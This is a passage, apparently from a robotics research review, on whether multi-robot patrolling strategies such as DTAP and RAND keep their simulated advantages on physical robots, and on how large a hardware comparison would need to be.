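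Interference between robots could have the opposite effect. In Farinelli and colleagues' simulations with four robots on Cumberland, two robots came within two metres of each other 2.7 to 6.9 times a minute under RAND, but at most 0.2 times a minute under DTAP. If such encounters hamper patrols more on hardware than in simulation, as Portugal and Rocha's results suggest, DTAP's advantage over RAND could be larger on physical robots. But DTAP's robots collided and blocked each other in Goeckner and colleagues' short conference-room test, so DTAP may lose this advantage in a small space.

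Other physical trials don't settle whether the results hold, because the trials of CBLS, SEBS, DTAP and RAND, including one Portugal and Rocha also ran with CBLS in a large indoor site, used different robots or measured different things. Researchers often compare newer strategies only in simulation, as Kobayashi and colleagues did when they compared theirs with ER and DTAP.

A proper test would run at least DTAP and RAND on the same robots in the same building. If the difference measured with TCML were ten percentage points, as in simulation, researchers would need about 330 independent 20-minute recordings (110 hours of patrol) for each strategy to detect it reliably. They could learn something much sooner from the random attacker, because the gaps in a recording give that attacker's exact chance of success at every point, without simulating individual attacks. This would show whether DTAP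 still leaves fewer openings than RAND on physical robots, but not whether an observer would find DTAP's openings easier to predict.
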